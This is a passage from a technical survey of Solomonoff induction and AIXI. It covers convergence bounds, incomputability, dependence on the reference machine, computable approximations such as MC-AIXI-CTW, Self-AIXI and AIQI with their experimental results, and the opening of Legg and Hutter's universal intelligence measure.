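Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, combines length and accuracy in a figure of merit, which is the length of a hypothesis's program plus −log2 of the probability it gave the data. Lower is better, and each extra bit halves the posterior. After 111 the coin scores 4 + 3 and "1110 repeated" scores 7 + 0, which is why they tie in the table. After 1110 the scores are 8 and 7, so the odds are two to one in favour of "1110 repeated". The figure of merit is also the length to which one could compress the data by writing down the hypothesis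 and then encoding whatever it failed to predict. This total is longer than necessary when the hypothesis is too elaborate or when it is too crude to predict the data well.

### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem concerns data from an unknown, possibly random process μ. It assumes that μ is computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability μ gives to any string. The theorem puts an upper bound on the total difference between the mixture's predictions and those of someone who knew μ from the start. This outline follows Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*.

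Since μ is computable, it is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. No term in the mixture is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the term for μ. For every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x)

This property is called dominance, and the rest of the proof depends on it. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(μ) × ln 2. The average of the left-hand side over strings of length n drawn from μ is the relative entropy between μ and ξ, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This average is also at most K(μ) × ln 2 for every n.

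The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The relative entropy therefore splits into n parts, one for each prediction. For a single prediction, take the difference between the true and the predicted probability of each possible symbol, square the differences and add them up. The result is never greater than the relative entropy for that prediction. Summing over all the predictions gives

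expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

For a process with a 1,000-bit description, the limit on the total squared error is about 693. Solomonoff's limit is half of this because he counted only the error in the probability of a 1, not the matching error for a 0. A predictor that gave a fair coin a 0.6 chance of landing 1 would have a squared error of 0.02 each time and would reach the limit of 693 after about 35,000 symbols. Since the limit stays the same however long the data continue, the errors must shrink towards zero.

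If μ is deterministic, a simpler argument gives a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol with the higher probability under the mixture. When a guess is wrong, the true symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake at least halves the probability that the mixture gives to the true sequence. By dominance, that probability never falls below 2^−K(μ), so the predictor makes at most K(μ) mistakes, or 1,000 for a 1,000-bit program. In the four-hypothesis example, if the data are 1110 repeated, the limit is seven mistakes, and the mixture makes only one, at the fourth symbol.

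The theorem also covers data that mix pattern and noise, as real data often do. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. The probability that the predictor assigns to the correct digit will approach 1 at even positions and 1/2 at odd ones, without prior information that the positions differ.

Hutter extends the result to decisions that do not influence the data. In his example, a forecaster chooses each day between an umbrella and sunglasses, and each choice has a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the weather. If a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have a total loss of L, one who uses the mixture has an expected extra loss of at most 2D + 2√(L × D), where D is the relative entropy, which is at most K(μ) × ln 2. If K(μ) is 1,000, the extra loss is at most 18% of L when L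 is 100,000, and 1.7% when L is 10 million.

The limits are less useful when K(μ) is large. Solomonoff imagines asking a system many questions about algebra until its errors are tiny, and then switching to linguistics. The errors would probably grow after the switch, and the theorem allows this. A process that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, so the limit was higher from the start. For a process as complicated as a city or an economy, the limit could exceed the total error an observer would accumulate in a lifetime.

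### The assumption that the data are computable

Hutter considers the assumption very weak because, he argues, all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature is not subject to the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

One version of the result requires no averaging and no assumption about where the data come from. Each predictor's loss on a symbol is −log2 of the probability it gave that symbol, so a confident and correct prediction adds almost nothing to the total. Dominance then implies that, on any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis ν in it by at most K(ν) bits. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* gives the example of a mixture that contains an exact copy of the reader, trying to predict the same sequence.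 The copy starts with a very low weight because a person takes so many bits to describe, but the mixture's total loss can never exceed the copy's by more than that number of bits.

This is a strong guarantee for a sceptic who doubts that nature is computable but accepts that all usable prediction methods are computable. If any such method succeeds on the data, the mixture will too, with at most a fixed amount of extra error. Sterkenburg objects that the mixture is not itself a usable method.

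### Why no computer can run the predictor

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string. If one did, another program could call it to find and print the first string with a K above a million bits. This second program, even with the first included, would be far shorter than a million bits, but by the definition of K, no program that short can print the string.

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a different argument, against Carnap's system of inductive logic, which shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, an algorithm can build a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. At each step, the algorithm runs the predictor on the sequence so far and adds the symbol given the lower probability, or a 0 if the probabilities are equal. The predictor therefore never gives the true next symbol a probability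 above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern, even though the sequence is computable because an algorithm builds it.

Levin's semimeasures come as close to avoiding this as seems possible. No program can list exactly the computable probability distributions, because it would have to exclude every machine that stalls. If stalling machines are allowed, a program can easily list all the machines, and the mixture over that list is itself a semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. The mixture therefore belongs to the class it dominates.

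That holds for the prior but not for the predictions. A prediction is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimates of both numbers rise, so the estimate of the ratio may go up or down. It converges to the right value, but the computer can never determine how large the remaining error is. Sterkenburg shows that an argument like Putnam's rules out anything better than this kind of approximation.

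Solomonoff called this kind of incomputability benign. He argued that in practice one searches for hypotheses with good figures of merit for as long as time allows and combines the best of them. One never learns how close the result is to the ideal, but one only needs to know how well it will predict, which one can estimate by testing it on data held back from the search. He even considered the incomputability desirable, because any computable method will always miss some patterns, however much time it has.

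Sterkenburg replies that someone who uses approximations still has to decide when to stop searching and issue a forecast. If a rule settles this, the search and the rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it like any other. This seems right, and it means that no approximation keeps the guarantee for all computable patterns. It does not refute Solomonoff's more practical point that longer searches can find better hypotheses.

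### The choice of machine

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the theory as a well-founded account of inductive reasoning in general. On this view, the theory puts Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, in mathematical form and shows that the advice works. Whether it shows this is disputed, starting with what counts as simple.

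Program length depends on the machine. The standard answer is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff proved in the 1960s. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K on U ≤ K on V + c

The constant is the length of an interpreter for V that runs on U. Putting this interpreter in front of any program for V makes it a program for U. The same holds in the other direction with another constant, so any string's complexity on U and its complexity on V differ by at most a fixed number of bits. For long strings this difference is a negligible fraction of the total.

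But the constant appears in an exponent, so if the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, one machine may give a hypothesis 2^1000 times the weight the other gives it. The constant also has no upper limit across all pairs of machines. Sterkenburg points out that for any fixed string, one can choose two machines that make the difference in its complexity as large as one likes.

In the four-hypothesis example, changing the machine can reverse the prediction. Suppose a different machine has a three-bit program for "1110 repeated" and needs seven bits for "all ones". After 111, the posteriors of these two hypotheses swap, and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 drops from 11/12 to 1/12. Neth makes the same point with Python programs, where printing 0s for ever takes fewer characters than printing ten 0s and then 1s for ever. The order is reversed on a machine that has the second pattern as a basic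 operation. He calls such machines "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined an emerald as "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and which is simpler depends on which words one treats as basic.

Defenders can answer that the choice of machine does limited damage. If the data are all ones, the predictor with the odd machine makes one mistake, at the fourth symbol, which rules out "1110 repeated". Changing the machine adds at most the length of the interpreter to K(μ) in the bound on total error. An interpreter between commonly used programming languages is short compared with the billions of bits in a large body of data. Neth also grants that the predictions of any two such priors, suitably rescaled, almost surely converge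 as the data accumulate.

This answer works well only when data are plentiful. The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce, and Solomonoff admitted that with the small samples common in artificial intelligence, the choice of machine could change the results considerably. The answer also assumes that the same data will arrive whatever is predicted. An agent that acts on its predictions may never make the observations that would correct them, as with the untried lever, so a badly chosen machine can harm it permanently.

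### Whether the theorem justifies a preference for simplicity

One argument for favouring simple hypotheses uses basic probability rather than a theorem about prediction. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 hypotheses can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more. There are also only finitely many programs of any given length. Every prior over infinitely many programs therefore favours short ones, in the sense that the total weight it puts on programs longer than n bits shrinks towards zero as n grows.

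This condition is very weak, because a prior can put 90% of its weight on a single program of a billion bits and still satisfy it. The reasoning also works for any ordering that has finitely many hypotheses at each level. For example, if one ranked hypotheses by the number of q's in their descriptions plus the length of those descriptions, the weight would have to shrink along that ranking too.

Hutter argues for the weights 2^−K by comparing them with any rival set of weights that a program can approximate from below. The rival's weight for any hypothesis can exceed 2^−K by at most a constant factor, so switching to the rival can lower the limit on total error by at most a constant amount. That amount depends on the length of the program that specifies the rival weights. The argument therefore shows that 2^−K does nearly as well as any simple rival, but it measures simplicity by program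 length, which is the measure it was supposed to justify.

The no-free-lunch results of machine learning theory are an argument against favouring short programs. If every binary sequence of length n is equally probable, half of the sequences that begin with any given string continue with a 0 and half with a 1. Every method of guessing the next bit is therefore right half the time on average, and a method that does better on some sequences must do worse on others. Compressible sequences are also rare. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in 1,000 has such a program. A prior that favours short programs gives these strings much more probability than a uniform prior would.

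These results are consistent with the convergence theorem. If all sequences are equally probable, the data are fair coin tosses, and the probabilities Solomonoff's predictor assigns will converge to 1/2, which is the best any method can do. There is also no special reason to believe that all sequences are equally probable. That is a strong assumption, since it implies that past data give no information about future data. But the results do show that no method predicts well without some assumption about the data. Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method, including Solomonoff's, has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that suits some circumstances and fails in others.

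His main objection is that the proof relies only on dominance, which any mixture has if it gives every computable process some positive weight. Even if those weights were chosen at random, the errors would still shrink to zero. Sterkenburg adds that the link between probability and program length is also optional. The coin that generates the machine's input can be biased to land 1 two-thirds of the time, which makes the input 111 eight times as probable as 000, although both are three bits long. Levin's construction, applied to all suitable machines, still yields the same collection of priors. The guarantee therefore holds whether or not the priors are described in terms of simplicity, so it is hard to see how it supports simplicity.

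The weights still determine how fast the predictor learns. The limit on total error is ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true process, so weights of 2^−K give the smallest errors when the true process has a short program. But using this to justify a preference for simple hypotheses is circular, because it assumes that the world is simple, as measured on the chosen machine. The same argument would support a preference for any other kind of hypothesis in a world that matched it. Simple theories have done well in science so far, but expecting that to continue is an induction from past cases, and induction is what needed to be justified.

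### Neth's dilemma

Neth shows that two defences of the theory undermine each other. The first, that the different priors converge, is a reply to the charge that the choice of machine is arbitrary. The second, that computable approximations exist, is a reply to the charge that nobody can use the theory.

Two priors are sure to converge only if they agree about which events have probability zero. Solomonoff's priors meet this condition because each of them dominates all the others. But Putnam's construction shows that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different priors may rule out different ones. Take two computable priors, one that treats the data as fair coin tosses and another that puts half its weight on the coin and half on "all zeros". If the data are all zeros, the second prior gives "all zeros" a probability above 0.999 after ten symbols,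 while the first still gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 after a million. Neither is a serious approximation to Solomonoff's prior, but nothing guarantees that two serious ones will avoid a similar split. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, the first must also give some probability to the two drifting towards complete disagreement while they see the same evidence.

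One reply is to accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. But they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. Another reply is that the agent's real prior is the incomputable one, and the approximations are only tools for working out what it implies. Neth doubts that any physical agent could have such a prior, since its representations and actions would both come from a computable process.

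Sterkenburg makes a related objection to treating the theory as a gold standard for real systems. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine on which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor, unless it comes with a reason to prefer some machines. He applies the same criticism to recent attempts to explain the success of neural networks by a built-in preference for simple functions. He thinks finding such a preference is only the start of an explanation, which must also cover what kinds of data the preference suits.

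The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who claims that the theory supplies one objective prior for machines to use. As Neth acknowledges, it is much less of a problem for someone who, like Savage, expects a prior to reflect a particular person's beliefs. Solomonoff long considered the prior's dependence on the reference machine a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice, but he ended up close to Savage's position and came to see the choice of machine as the natural place to put what one already knows. A researcher who expects certain concepts to be useful can give them short codes on the reference machine, so that hypotheses built from them start with more weight and need less data to prevail.

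## AIXI and its computable versions, from 2000

After the symbols 111, the four-hypothesis predictor in the last section gave another 1 a probability of 11/12. Suppose an agent with the same beliefs can take a bet that gains it 1 unit of utility if the next symbol is a 1. If it would lose 10 units on a 0, it expects to gain 11/12 − 10/12, or 1/12, and should accept. If it would lose 12 units, it expects 11/12 − 12/12, a loss of 1/12, and should decline. The decision depends on both the probability and the agent's utilities, and Solomonoff's theory supplies only the probability.

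In 2000 Hutter combined Solomonoff's theory of prediction with a rule for choosing actions. His agent, AIXI, predicts with a version of Solomonoff's prior in which the programs respond to the agent's actions. Its utility is the sum of its future rewards.

### The equation

In cycle t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept xₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give AIXI's choice in a form equivalent to this:

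aₜ = arg max_aₜ Σ_xₜ … max_aₜ₊ₘ Σ_xₜ₊ₘ (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q)

Here "arg max" means the action that maximizes the expression to its right, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The last sum covers every program q that prints the percepts x₁ to xₜ₊ₘ when a universal machine runs it with the actions a₁ to aₜ₊ₘ as input.

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each program q is a candidate environment with weight 2^−ℓ(q), as in Solomonoff's prior. The sum excludes any program that would have printed anything other than the percepts the agent has already received. Bayes' rule would also divide the remaining weights by their total, but the equation omits this step because the total is the same for every action, so dividing by it doesn't change the best action.

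One can also write the last sum as Σ 2^−K(ρ) × ρ(x₁ … xₜ₊ₘ | a₁ … aₜ₊ₘ), where the environments ρ may be random. This is the mixture from the last section, except that its probabilities depend on the actions.

The bracket adds up the rewards along one possible future. The operations to its left alternate between averaging over percepts, which the agent does not control, and maximising over actions, which it chooses. The calculation starts with the final cycle, finds the best last action for every history that could lead up to it, and works back to the present.

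The number m is the horizon, which limits how far ahead the agent looks. Many later versions of AIXI use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 instead, and maximise the expected value of

(1 − γ) × (rₜ + γ × rₜ₊₁ + γ² × rₜ₊₂ + …)

If every reward is between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − γ keeps the total in that range. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 cycles carry 99% of the weight, so the agent behaves much as if it had a horizon of 459 cycles.

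### When it pays to explore

In a variant of the two-lever example from the opening section, lever A always pays 0.6. Lever B either always pays 1, which the agent thinks has a probability of 0.3, or always pays 0. One pull of B reveals which kind it is. With n pulls left, pulling A every time earns 0.6n. If the agent tries B first, it earns n in the good case, and 0.6 × (n − 1) in the bad case because it switches to A after one pull. The average is

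0.3 × n + 0.7 × 0.6 × (n − 1) = 0.72n − 0.42

| Pulls left | Always A | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.78 |

Trying B first is the better plan if there are at least four pulls. With unlimited pulls and a discount factor γ, it is better if γ is above 5/7.

This result comes from the order of the operations in AIXI's equation. If the agent had to fix its whole sequence of pulls in advance, each pull of B would be worth 0.3 on average and each pull of A 0.6, so it would never pull B. In the equation, the maximisation for the second pull comes after the sum over the first percept, so the agent can choose a different second action for each result of the first.

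The agent's choice also depends on its horizon. An agent that looks only three pulls ahead prefers A, and because it learns nothing about B from pulling A, it makes the same choice on every cycle. Over a million pulls it would earn 600,000, while the plan of trying B first is worth about 720,000 on average. Computable versions of AIXI run into this problem because looking far ahead usually takes too much computation.

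### What AIXI is certain to learn

Solomonoff's convergence theorem also holds for an agent that acts. Veness and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of actions and any computable environment μ, the expected total squared error of the mixture's predictions is at most K(μ) × ln 2, the same limit as in Solomonoff's theorem. It follows, as *The New AI* states, that AIXI's predictions of its next input, given its past inputs and actions, converge to the true probabilities if those are computable.

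The theorem limits the agent's prediction errors only for the actions it takes. An agent that always pulls lever A makes no errors about B, so it stays within the limit while still giving B a 0.3 chance of being the good lever.

If some policy's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in a class, then so does the average reward of a Bayesian agent whose mixture covers that class. This condition is hard to meet. For example, an agent might face two doors that lock behind it, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to no reward. If the class contains both arrangements of the doors, no policy does well in both, so the result doesn't apply. The class of all computable environments contains many such pairs, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that an unfortunate choice of universal machine can make AIXI perform very badly.

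### How far AIXI is from computable

Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that eventually converge to them. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) used the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they are from being computable. He proved that AIXI is not limit computable, so no program can produce a series of guesses that is certain to settle on AIXI's action.

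The difficulty arises with exact ties. A computer can estimate the value of each action ever more closely. If one action is better than the rest, its estimate will eventually stay highest. If two actions are exactly equal, their estimates may keep switching order forever, and the computer cannot distinguish this from a small difference it has yet to resolve. Leike shows that the difficulty disappears for an agent that accepts any action whose value is within some fixed margin ε of the best. Such an agent can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by a set amount. Because the estimates converge, it will switch only finitely often.

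Hutter's AIXItl is fully computable. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and gives an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl accepts only estimates that are provably no higher than the true value, then takes the action with the highest accepted estimate.

AIXItl is more an existence proof than a design, because the number of programs it must run in every cycle roughly doubles with each bit added to the length limit l. At l = 100, there are more than 10^30. Veness and colleagues class AIXItl among algorithms that are not practical in general, though related methods have worked in particular cases.

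### MC-AIXI-CTW: the prediction half

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that runs on a desktop computer. It replaces the mixture over all programs with context-tree weighting, a method for predicting binary sequences, and replaces exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which had already proved effective in computer Go.

The hypotheses in context-tree weighting are trees that determine how many of the latest bits matter for predicting the next one. One tree, for example, looks at the last bit and stops if it is a 1, but looks one bit further back if it is a 0. This gives three contexts: histories ending in 1, in 10 and in 00. Each context has its own running estimate. If a context has been followed by a zeros and b ones so far, the estimated probability that a 1 comes next is

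(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

The prior favours small trees. A tree whose shape takes n bits to write down has weight 2⁻ⁿ. If contexts are at most three bits long, the tree above takes five bits and has weight 1/32, while a tree with a single context takes one bit and has weight 1/2.

For example, suppose each tree can use at most the previous bit as context, and the sequence so far is 01010, with the first 0 serving only as context. Two trees are possible, each with prior weight 1/2. The first uses a single context for all four remaining bits, which are two 1s and two 0s. It gives those bits a probability of 3/128 and predicts another 1 with probability 1/2. The second uses separate contexts for bits that follow a 0, which have all been 1s, and bits that follow a 1, which have all been 0s. It gives the same four bits a probability of 18/128 and predicts a 1 with probability 5/6. The second tree's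 posterior weight is therefore 6/7, and the mixture gives a 1 a probability of 6/7 × 5/6 + 1/7 × 1/2, or about 0.79.

With a depth of three there are 26 trees, and with a depth of 96, which the program used for most of its tasks, there are more than 2^(2^95). At each point where a tree could branch, the algorithm takes the equally weighted average of two probabilities of the data, one for stopping there and one for branching. Repeating this from the deepest level up to the root gives the exact mixture over all the trees without listing them, and the work for each new bit grows in proportion to the depth.

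To use the method in an agent, the program encodes every action, observation and reward as bits. The trees predict the observation and reward bits, using the action bits as context. If the environment follows fixed rules that depend only on a limited number of recent cycles, the total squared prediction error grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

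### MC-AIXI-CTW: the planning half

Full planning is out of the question even for tic-tac-toe. With 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations in each cycle, there are about 10^47 paths to examine nine cycles ahead. Monte Carlo tree search samples some of them instead. Each simulation starts from the present and moves through the part of the future that earlier simulations have explored. At each point it takes the action with the highest value of

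average return + C × √(log T / Tₐ)

where the average return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, Tₐ is the number of those that took action a, and C is a constant. The square root favours neglected actions. When the simulation reaches new ground, it adds one point to the tree, takes random actions up to the horizon, and uses the total reward to update the averages along its path.

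During a simulation, the program updates the context trees on the imagined percepts as if they were real, and it reverses those updates afterwards. The plan can therefore account for what the agent would learn, as in the lever example. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the values that full planning would give.

In practice the horizon was between 2 and 12 cycles, which is often too short for exploration to increase the total reward within it. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions while learning, at a rate that began at 90% or more and then decayed. They acknowledge this departure from the theory as a limitation.

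### Results on nine tasks

They tested the program on nine tasks. After a period of learning, it acted for 5,000 cycles without forced exploration, and its score was its average reward per cycle. The last column of the table gives the score when the search was replaced by a simpler planner, which tries each first action followed by random ones and builds no tree.

| Task | Cycles of learning | Simulations per action | Score | Score without tree |
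|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

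These scores are at or near the best possible. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best response is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. This scores 1 point in a quarter of the rounds and breaks even on average in the rest, for an overall average of 0.25. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent could average at most 1/18, or about 0.056, against its opponent.

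The tree made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. The agent starts on a chair and must find out which of two doors hides a pot of gold and which hides a tiger. Listening gives a correct answer 85% of the time, but only while the agent is seated, and it has to stand before it can open a door. Opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100, so the agent must listen, stand and open in that order. On most of the other tasks the simpler planner did about as well, and Veness and colleagues conclude that learning an accurate model mattered more on those tasks than planning several steps ahead.

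The program matched or beat two other general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where a comparison was possible. But it needed a lot of experience, including five million cycles for a game with three cards. It was also slow, taking 12.6 seconds to choose a single action in Extended Tiger.

The ninth task was a version of the video game Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could not see the whole maze. In each cycle it received 16 bits, which indicated where there were walls next to it, in which directions it could see a ghost or food, whether it could smell food nearby, and whether a power pill was active. It gained 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze. It lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 if a ghost caught it.

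The agent's score rose with more experience and more simulations. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when that is the right thing to do, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. Its short memory may explain the second failure. One cycle of this game takes 26 bits, so the agent's 96-bit context covered fewer than four cycles, and the agent searched only four cycles ahead.

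This program lacks most of AIXI's generality. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, while context-tree weighting contains only environments whose next bit depends on a short stretch of recent history. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound. The experiments show that a simplicity-weighted mixture combined with planning can learn a range of small tasks without having its hypotheses specially adjusted for each one, but they are weak evidence about how AIXI itself would perform.

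### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own behaviour

Planning is the more wasteful half of AIXI because it repeats the whole search in every cycle. Catt, Grau and colleagues (2023) proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that instead learns to predict its own behaviour. It has the usual mixture over environments and a second mixture over policies. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that each candidate policy in the second mixture gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the agent's actions.

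For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would receive if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. As its choices improve, its predictions of its later choices should improve too, which makes its estimates more accurate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, since we plan without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

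In the lever example, the agent's choice depends on its self-model. Suppose the agent has four pulls left and is sure it would return to A if B paid nothing. If it is also sure it would stay with B after a success, trying B is worth 2.46, as before, so it tries B. If it expects to return to A whatever happens, trying B is worth only 0.3 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.1, so it pulls A, which is worth 2.4. To try B, it must be more than 5/6 confident that it would stay with B after a success. An agent that has never pulled B has no direct evidence of whether it would.

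The agent might also treat its own action as evidence about its policy. If it pulls B, it might infer that its policy is adventurous and expect to act more adventurously later. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that the definition of the agent's estimate of its future actions determines whether Self-AIXI reasons like an evidential or a causal decision theorist, the division that Newcomb's problem exposed.

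Catt and colleagues announced a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee report in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that the proof relied on unjustified assumptions, including one called off-policy sensibility, which concerns the agent's estimates for courses of action it does not follow. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) raises a stronger objection. It proves that if an agent plans any fixed number of steps ahead and relies on self-prediction after that, there are a computable environment and a universal machine for which it never becomes optimal. Self-AIXI plans one step ahead, so it does not always converge to AIXI.

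Kim and Lee repair the result by adding random exploration. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − τ and picks an action at random with probability τ. With two actions and τ = 0.1, it takes each one at least 5% of the time, so any particular sequence of five actions has a probability of at least 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. Because no such sequence's probability can fall below this, the agent's errors about each one must shrink as its overall prediction error shrinks towards zero.

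The rest of the proof builds from single actions to sequences of actions. If the agent could gain almost nothing by changing one action at any point in the next L cycles, it could gain little by changing all of them together. Rewards after L cycles make up at most γ^L of the total, which is tiny when L is large. The agent's expected reward from each point on is therefore within some margin ε of the best possible, where ε depends on τ. This result is weaker than the original claim, and it does not conflict with the negative theorem, which concerns agents without forced exploration.

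### AIQI: no model of the environment

Reinforcement learning programs learn from rewards by trial and error, and most of those in practical use do not build a model of their environment. According to Leike, programs with a model tend to need less data, but they need more computation. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, is the first without such a model to be proved nearly optimal in general environments. The name stands for "universal AI with Q-induction", where Q is the usual symbol for the value of an action.

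AIQI predicts its return, which is the discounted sum of the next H rewards, rounded down to one of M evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are rules that assign probabilities to the next return, given the history and an action. In each cycle, AIQI uses its mixture of these rules to calculate each available action's expected return, and takes the action with the highest expected return. With probability τ it picks an action at random instead.

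The return for an action is not available until H cycles have passed. AIQI therefore writes past returns into its history only once every N cycles, where N is at least H, and uses N separate predictors in turn. If H and N are both 4, for example, the predictor used in cycle 21 has a history that includes the returns for cycles 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. The return for cycle 17 covers the rewards of cycles 17 to 20, so all five returns are available by cycle 21.

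With the two levers and τ = 0.1, AIQI pulls B at random at least once every 20 cycles on average, so it soon finds out which kind of lever B is. Unlike AIXI, it does not have to work out that the information is worth having. But it never stops exploring, so if B gives no reward, the random pulls lower its average reward by 0.03 per cycle.

The guarantee is that AIQI's expected reward from the present onward will, with probability 1, eventually stay within ε of the best possible. This is a standard that AIXI does not meet for small ε, because its choices are never random. The theorem requires:

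- an exploration rate τ of at most ε(1 − γ)/10
- at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) levels of return
- a return horizon H long enough that γ^H is at most ε(1 − γ)/10
- a period N that exceeds H by at least the number of cycles it takes for γ to shrink to ε/5

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this means an exploration rate of at most 0.001, at least 1,000 levels, H = 66 and N of at least 104. The theorem also has a grain-of-truth condition, which requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the true probabilities of the returns, and these depend on AIQI's own behaviour.

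"The best possible" here means the best from the agent's current situation. If a random action sends AIQI through the wrong one of two doors that lock behind it, the best possible reward from then on is zero, so AIQI meets the standard by earning zero. If an irreversibly harmful action is always available, an agent that explores at a constant rate will almost certainly take it eventually.

AIQI also learns poorly from watching others. In an example based on Kim and Lee's proof, pressing button 1 throughout an episode earns 1 at the end, starting with button 1 and later pressing another earns 0, and starting with any other button earns 0.2. AIQI watches a demonstrator who often starts with button 1 but keeps pressing it to the end only one time in ten. It learns that starting with button 1 earns 0.1 on average, so it chooses another button. An agent with a model of the environment could work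 out that pressing button 1 every time earns 1. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI can learn to act optimally from another agent's history whenever some policy can.

Kim and Lee also tested a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which uses context-tree weighting to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs of each. They set H to MC-AIXI-CTW's horizon, which was 4 cycles for rock-paper-scissors, 2 for Kuhn poker and 12 for the grid. The rate of random exploration began at 99.9% and decayed, but never below 1%. With the same computing time, AIQI-CTW did better on all three tasks because it chose each action without running simulations.

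The comparison was about speed, and the limits on computation put MC-AIXI-CTW at a disadvantage. Its runs ended after 10,000 cycles, compared with 100,000 for AIQI-CTW, and on the grid it had 40 simulations per action, where Veness and colleagues had used 500. Kim and Lee note that it can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. Their theorem does not explain AIQI-CTW's success. The program used nine levels of return in the two games, and with so few levels the theorem's conditions require an ε above 1, which every policy satisfies because all values lie between 0 and 1.

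## Measuring intelligence, and proofs that the choice of prior decides the result, from 2007

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the theory behind AIXI to define a measure of intelligence that applies to any agent. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers proved that AIXI can stop exploring too early, and that with a badly chosen prior it can get almost the lowest score.

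### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter's informal definition, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they took the goal to be reward and the range to be every computable environment whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent with policy π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

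where the sum covers all these environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. The cap on total reward replaces a discount factor. Any fixed discount factor would limit how far ahead an agent needs to look, and for every such limit there is a task that requires more foresight.

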